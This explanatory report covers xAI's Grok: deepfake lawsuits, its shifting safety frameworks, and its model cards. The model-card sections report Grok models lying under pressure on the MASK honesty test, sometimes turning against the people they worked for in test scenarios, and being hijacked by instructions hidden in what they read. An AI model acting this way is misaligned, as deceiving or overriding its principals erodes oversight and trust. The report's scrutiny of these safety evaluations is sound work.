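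Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI in London over fake sexualised images of her, including a video that showed her being drugged before an assault. xAI says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that the remaining images cannot breach her privacy because reasonable people would see them as obviously fictitious. It also argues that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that xAI admits to rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If so, it is hard for xAI to claim it played no part in making the images, whatever the court decides about privacy.

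The European Commission opened its case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low-risk. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect this December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will solve the problem while the existing ones go unenforced. French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation that also covers Holocaust denial and data handling. They searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

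California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A group of 35 attorneys general sent xAI their own demands a week later. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by American states, alleging that the company had misled people about Grok's safety, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

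Several private cases are also under way. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over explicit images of her (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). That month another federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, which xAI is challenging with the Trump administration's support (Raw Story, *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law*, 2026).

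Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored it within weeks. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. SpaceX set aside $354 million in its August accounts for probable litigation costs, but that sum also covers other privacy cases and patent disputes, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. The share for Grok's images is therefore unclear.

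### Musk's personal part

The evidence of Musk's involvement is strongest for Grok's political answers. He publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them, and changes followed. It is an inference that he chose the wording of any prompt, but a small one, since he announced his corrections in advance.

Only suspicion links Musk to the May episode. He grew up in South Africa and has complained publicly about its treatment of white people, and the earlier unauthorised change had protected him from criticism. But an employee who wanted to please him, or someone who wanted to embarrass him, could have made both changes without asking. xAI could have settled the question by naming the person responsible for the May change, but it did not.

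In July Musk had publicly demanded a less cautious Grok and announced the update himself. Nobody has shown that he knew about the old instructions, and xAI's account of how they came back may well be true. He is still responsible for the direction he set, because xAI was loosening Grok's restraints at his urging when Grok failed.

Musk's jokes and his denial about the images are on record, but they do not establish that he decided against stronger safeguards. Virginia and Oregon allege that SpaceX knowingly built the product without such safeguards, but they have yet to prove it. *Le Monde* reported in March that French prosecutors suspect Musk himself of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The prosecutors have not shown what he knew and ordered.

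## What has xAI promised on safety, and has it kept its promises?

Dan Hendrycks, an outside researcher, and Jimmy Ba, a cofounder, are the two people who have publicly advised xAI on safety or been in charge of it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that published a statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He became xAI's safety adviser that July. Two years earlier, as a doctoral student, he had predicted that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. He takes a symbolic salary of $1 and owns no shares in xAI, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, according to Goldman's *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024).

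Hendrycks has influenced what xAI measures. He co-wrote three of the tests in its first safety framework: MASK, which tests honesty, and two tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. His token salary leaves him free to criticise xAI, but as an adviser he cannot delay a release, and his reputation can reassure the public about decisions he does not control. He was still advising the company in July 2025, but it is unclear whether he still does.

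No one is publicly known to have taken over Ba's safety work since he left in February 2026. xAI's current framework makes "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but does not name the owners.

### The promises

xAI had given up its public-benefit status by May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, it joined other large developers in a set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to define which risks it would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

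xAI had only a draft ready for Paris. It published the final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), that August, six months late. In July 2025 it had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out how developers can meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

California has since made some of this compulsory. SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed bill that Musk supported in 2024, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. xAI dated the second version of its framework, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), two days before the law took effect, and stated that it complied. On 30 June, xAI replaced it with *Frontier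 Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

### What the three frameworks commit xAI to

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | Malicious use and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Scale of harm | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
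| Public tests named | Six | The same six | None |
| Limit for biology and chemistry | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Unchanged | No figure |
| Limit for loss of control | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | Unchanged | No figure |
| If a model exceeds a limit | xAI may still release it if the expected benefits outweigh the risks | Unchanged | xAI may not release it until it judges the risk acceptable |

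The December version mostly adapted the August one to California's new law, including its definition of a catastrophe, which requires fewer casualties. In August xAI wrote that it planned to add more numerical limits. It repeated that sentence in December without having added any, and in June it removed the two limits it had.

Both 2025 versions fell short of the Seoul commitments. xAI had promised not to release a model if it could not keep the risks below its limits, but both versions allowed a release if "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks". xAI's example was reasonable, since a model that is good at hacking might do more good than harm when used by trusted defenders. But the clause did not limit such exceptions to trusted users, and xAI alone would judge the benefits.

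The June version is better in that it covers more kinds of harm and makes an acceptable level of risk a condition of release, with no exception for expected benefits. If a model is too risky, xAI can restrict it to trusted customers, remove features or assess it again after adding safeguards. xAI also promises a full assessment at least once a year, and smaller ones for events such as a new release or a serious incident.

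But nobody outside the company can tell what level of risk xAI considers unacceptable. Its June framework mentions "risk tiers" and thresholds without stating what they are, and it leaves the final decision to an "overall judgment". In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and cited the framework for their definition. The published text does not define them, though the numbers may exist in an internal document. Where xAI set the thresholds matters because Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22.1 percent.

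SB 53 may have perversely encouraged vaguer commitments. A company that must follow its own framework takes a legal risk with every precise number it publishes, and "acceptable" is much harder to violate than "fewer than 1 in 20". xAI has not given this as its reason, and it may have copied the vocabulary of the European code.

### The honesty limit

The limit for loss of control was the easiest of xAI's promises to check, because it rested on a public test, MASK, and xAI published the scores. MASK has 1,000 questions and measures lying separately from error. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. In a separate conversation, the tester asks neutrally what the model believes. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie only if the model's belief is consistent and the answer contradicts it.

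xAI promised to keep the rate below one in two, so a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It apparently did so even with a system prompt that told it to be honest, since xAI describes that instruction as its main safeguard against deception. The card and the framework have the same date, which means that xAI already knew Grok 4 would pass when it published the limit.

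Critics rightly called the limit weak. People can supervise an AI system by asking it questions only if it answers honestly much more than half the time. Lying under pressure is also only a small part of loss of control. A model could be honest on MASK and still resist being shut down, or it could behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. xAI acknowledged the second problem in the framework.

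In xAI's defence, MASK tempts models to lie, so Grok's 43 percent does not measure how often it lied in ordinary use. Some of the lies are closer to acting, because the tester assigned the model a part to play. xAI now uses a version of the test that leaves out obvious role-play, on which Grok 4.6 was dishonest 1.9 percent of the time and its predecessor 0.67 percent.

Those numbers are not comparable with the 43 percent, because xAI changed the grading as well as the model. The best evidence of real progress is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which in April reported a rate of 27 percent for that model, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4.20 could have met a stricter limit, but xAI dropped the limit in June instead of tightening it.

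xAI did not keep its promise on honesty with every model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gave a rate of about 72 percent for a model built for programming, well above the limit. xAI released it anyway. The framework's exception for expected benefits may have covered this, but xAI acknowledged in the card that people could also use the model for general chat.

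The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check. xAI developed the test for it with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but neither the Grok 4 nor the Grok 4.20 card gives the share of restricted questions that the model answered. The later card says only that a filter blocks almost all direct requests.

### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a system card, the document in which developers report a new model's safety tests and known risks. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI had not published one for earlier versions of Grok either, and it did not answer questions about whether a card existed.

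Researchers at competing companies objected publicly, which is unusual. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release without a report "reckless". He said the other large developers had problems too, but at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. OpenAI and Google had also released models before their cards were ready, which makes xAI's lapse less exceptional, but the others did publish some safety information about most of their strongest models.

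Hendrycks denied that xAI had done no testing and said that it had checked Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card that xAI published six weeks after the release supports him, since it contains results for biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion. According to the card, xAI concluded that Grok 4's biological knowledge was well beyond that of human experts and had added filters for this reason. The delay mattered because people had been using the model since July without this information.

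According to the card, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. But Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of AI models, reports that the model was less aligned than others Microsoft had tested and offered directly to customers, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft was offering Grok 4 to its own customers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the model's faults. Both findings can be true if xAI's questions were easier to recognise as harmful than Microsoft's.

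xAI then began to publish cards regularly. The Grok Code Fast 1 card followed within a week, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. By the time xAI completed the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026, the model was already available in its apps. That could be a problem under SB 53, although the law's duty applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and the card does not give Grok 4.20's. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* came out in July, and the Grok 4.6 card came out with the model in August.

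The Grok 4.20 card is the most informative about loss of control. xAI used an automated tool to test in invented situations whether the model would turn against the people it worked for. The model sometimes did when it found evidence of terrible harm, such as a plan to flood a village, but less often than earlier versions. xAI also gave outside testers an early version to examine for deception and scheming, but did not say who they were or what they found.

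For other results in that card, xAI left out Grok 4's figures, which were better. Grok 4.20 complied with 30 percent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models that act on their own, compared with 14 percent for Grok 4. In AgentDojo, where attackers try to hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, they succeeded 33 percent of the time against Grok 4.20 and 2 percent against Grok 4. xAI may have set up the tests differently, but it did not mention the change. It concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

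The Grok 4.6 card is longer and in some ways more candid. For instance, it shows that the model complied with 3.9 percent of the requests in one set of attacks on its safeguards, up from 1.5 percent for Grok 4.5. But it drops the audit for sabotage, even though Musk expects AI to become uncontrollable, and its section on the model's behaviour covers only honesty and flattery.

It is unclear whether Grok 4.7, which xAI released on 21 September 2026, came with a model card. xAI said the model had set records for blocking malicious requests on two tests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). One of them, HackerBench, is xAI's own.

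### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that Musk signed. He gave it $10 million in 2015, so it has no obvious reason to be hostile to him. In December 2025, its index gave xAI a D (a score of 1.17) and ranked it fourth of eight companies. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F (0.65) and ranked it seventh of nine.

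The institute collects evidence on 37 points in six areas, and seven outside experts grade the companies in the areas they know. They use American school grades, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six areas. The results for xAI in July were:

| Area | xAI's grade |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- |
| Current harms | F |
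| Safety frameworks | D |
| Existential safety | F |
| Governance and accountability | F |
| Information sharing | D |

The experts objected to the sexualised images Grok had made, including images of children. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they found that nobody at xAI had clear authority to decide what happens when a model exceeds a limit, which made the limits "effectively non-binding". One expert saw "gaping holes" in the tests, such as the lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

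The grade partly measures openness. The institute relies mostly on public information and admits that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI's F was only 0.22 points below the D- of the company just above it. No company did better than a C+, and six of the nine, including xAI, got an F for existential safety. But xAI stopped answering questions about safety, so a low grade for transparency is largely fair.

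The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI published its latest framework and the Grok 4.6 card. The framework addresses part of the criticism by requiring xAI to find the risk acceptable before it releases a model, but it still does not identify who decides. The card includes three tests of how well Grok does AI research and engineering, but xAI presents the results as a selling point and does not discuss them as a danger.

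### Complaints from former staff

In February 2026, two former employees told The Verge, a technology news site, that xAI was neglecting safety. One said Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*). Both spoke anonymously, and people who leave a company unhappy may exaggerate. Their account fits the internal documents that put the safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. It fits less well with the Grok 4.20 card from two months later, because xAI staff evidently did the audit carefully.

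According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state has made a related allegation in a lawsuit against xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally. The state claims that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. If the state has those warnings in writing, they would be much stronger evidence than anonymous interviews.

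Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that it had wrongfully fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. He says that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to make safety a priority, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). There is no known ruling on his claims, and xAI may have had another reason to dismiss him. In its August 2025 framework, xAI had promised that employees could report violations of the framework anonymously and without retaliation. Kim complained to his supervisors, and his complaints may not have concerned the framework, but if his account is right, xAI broke the spirit of that promise about a month after making it.
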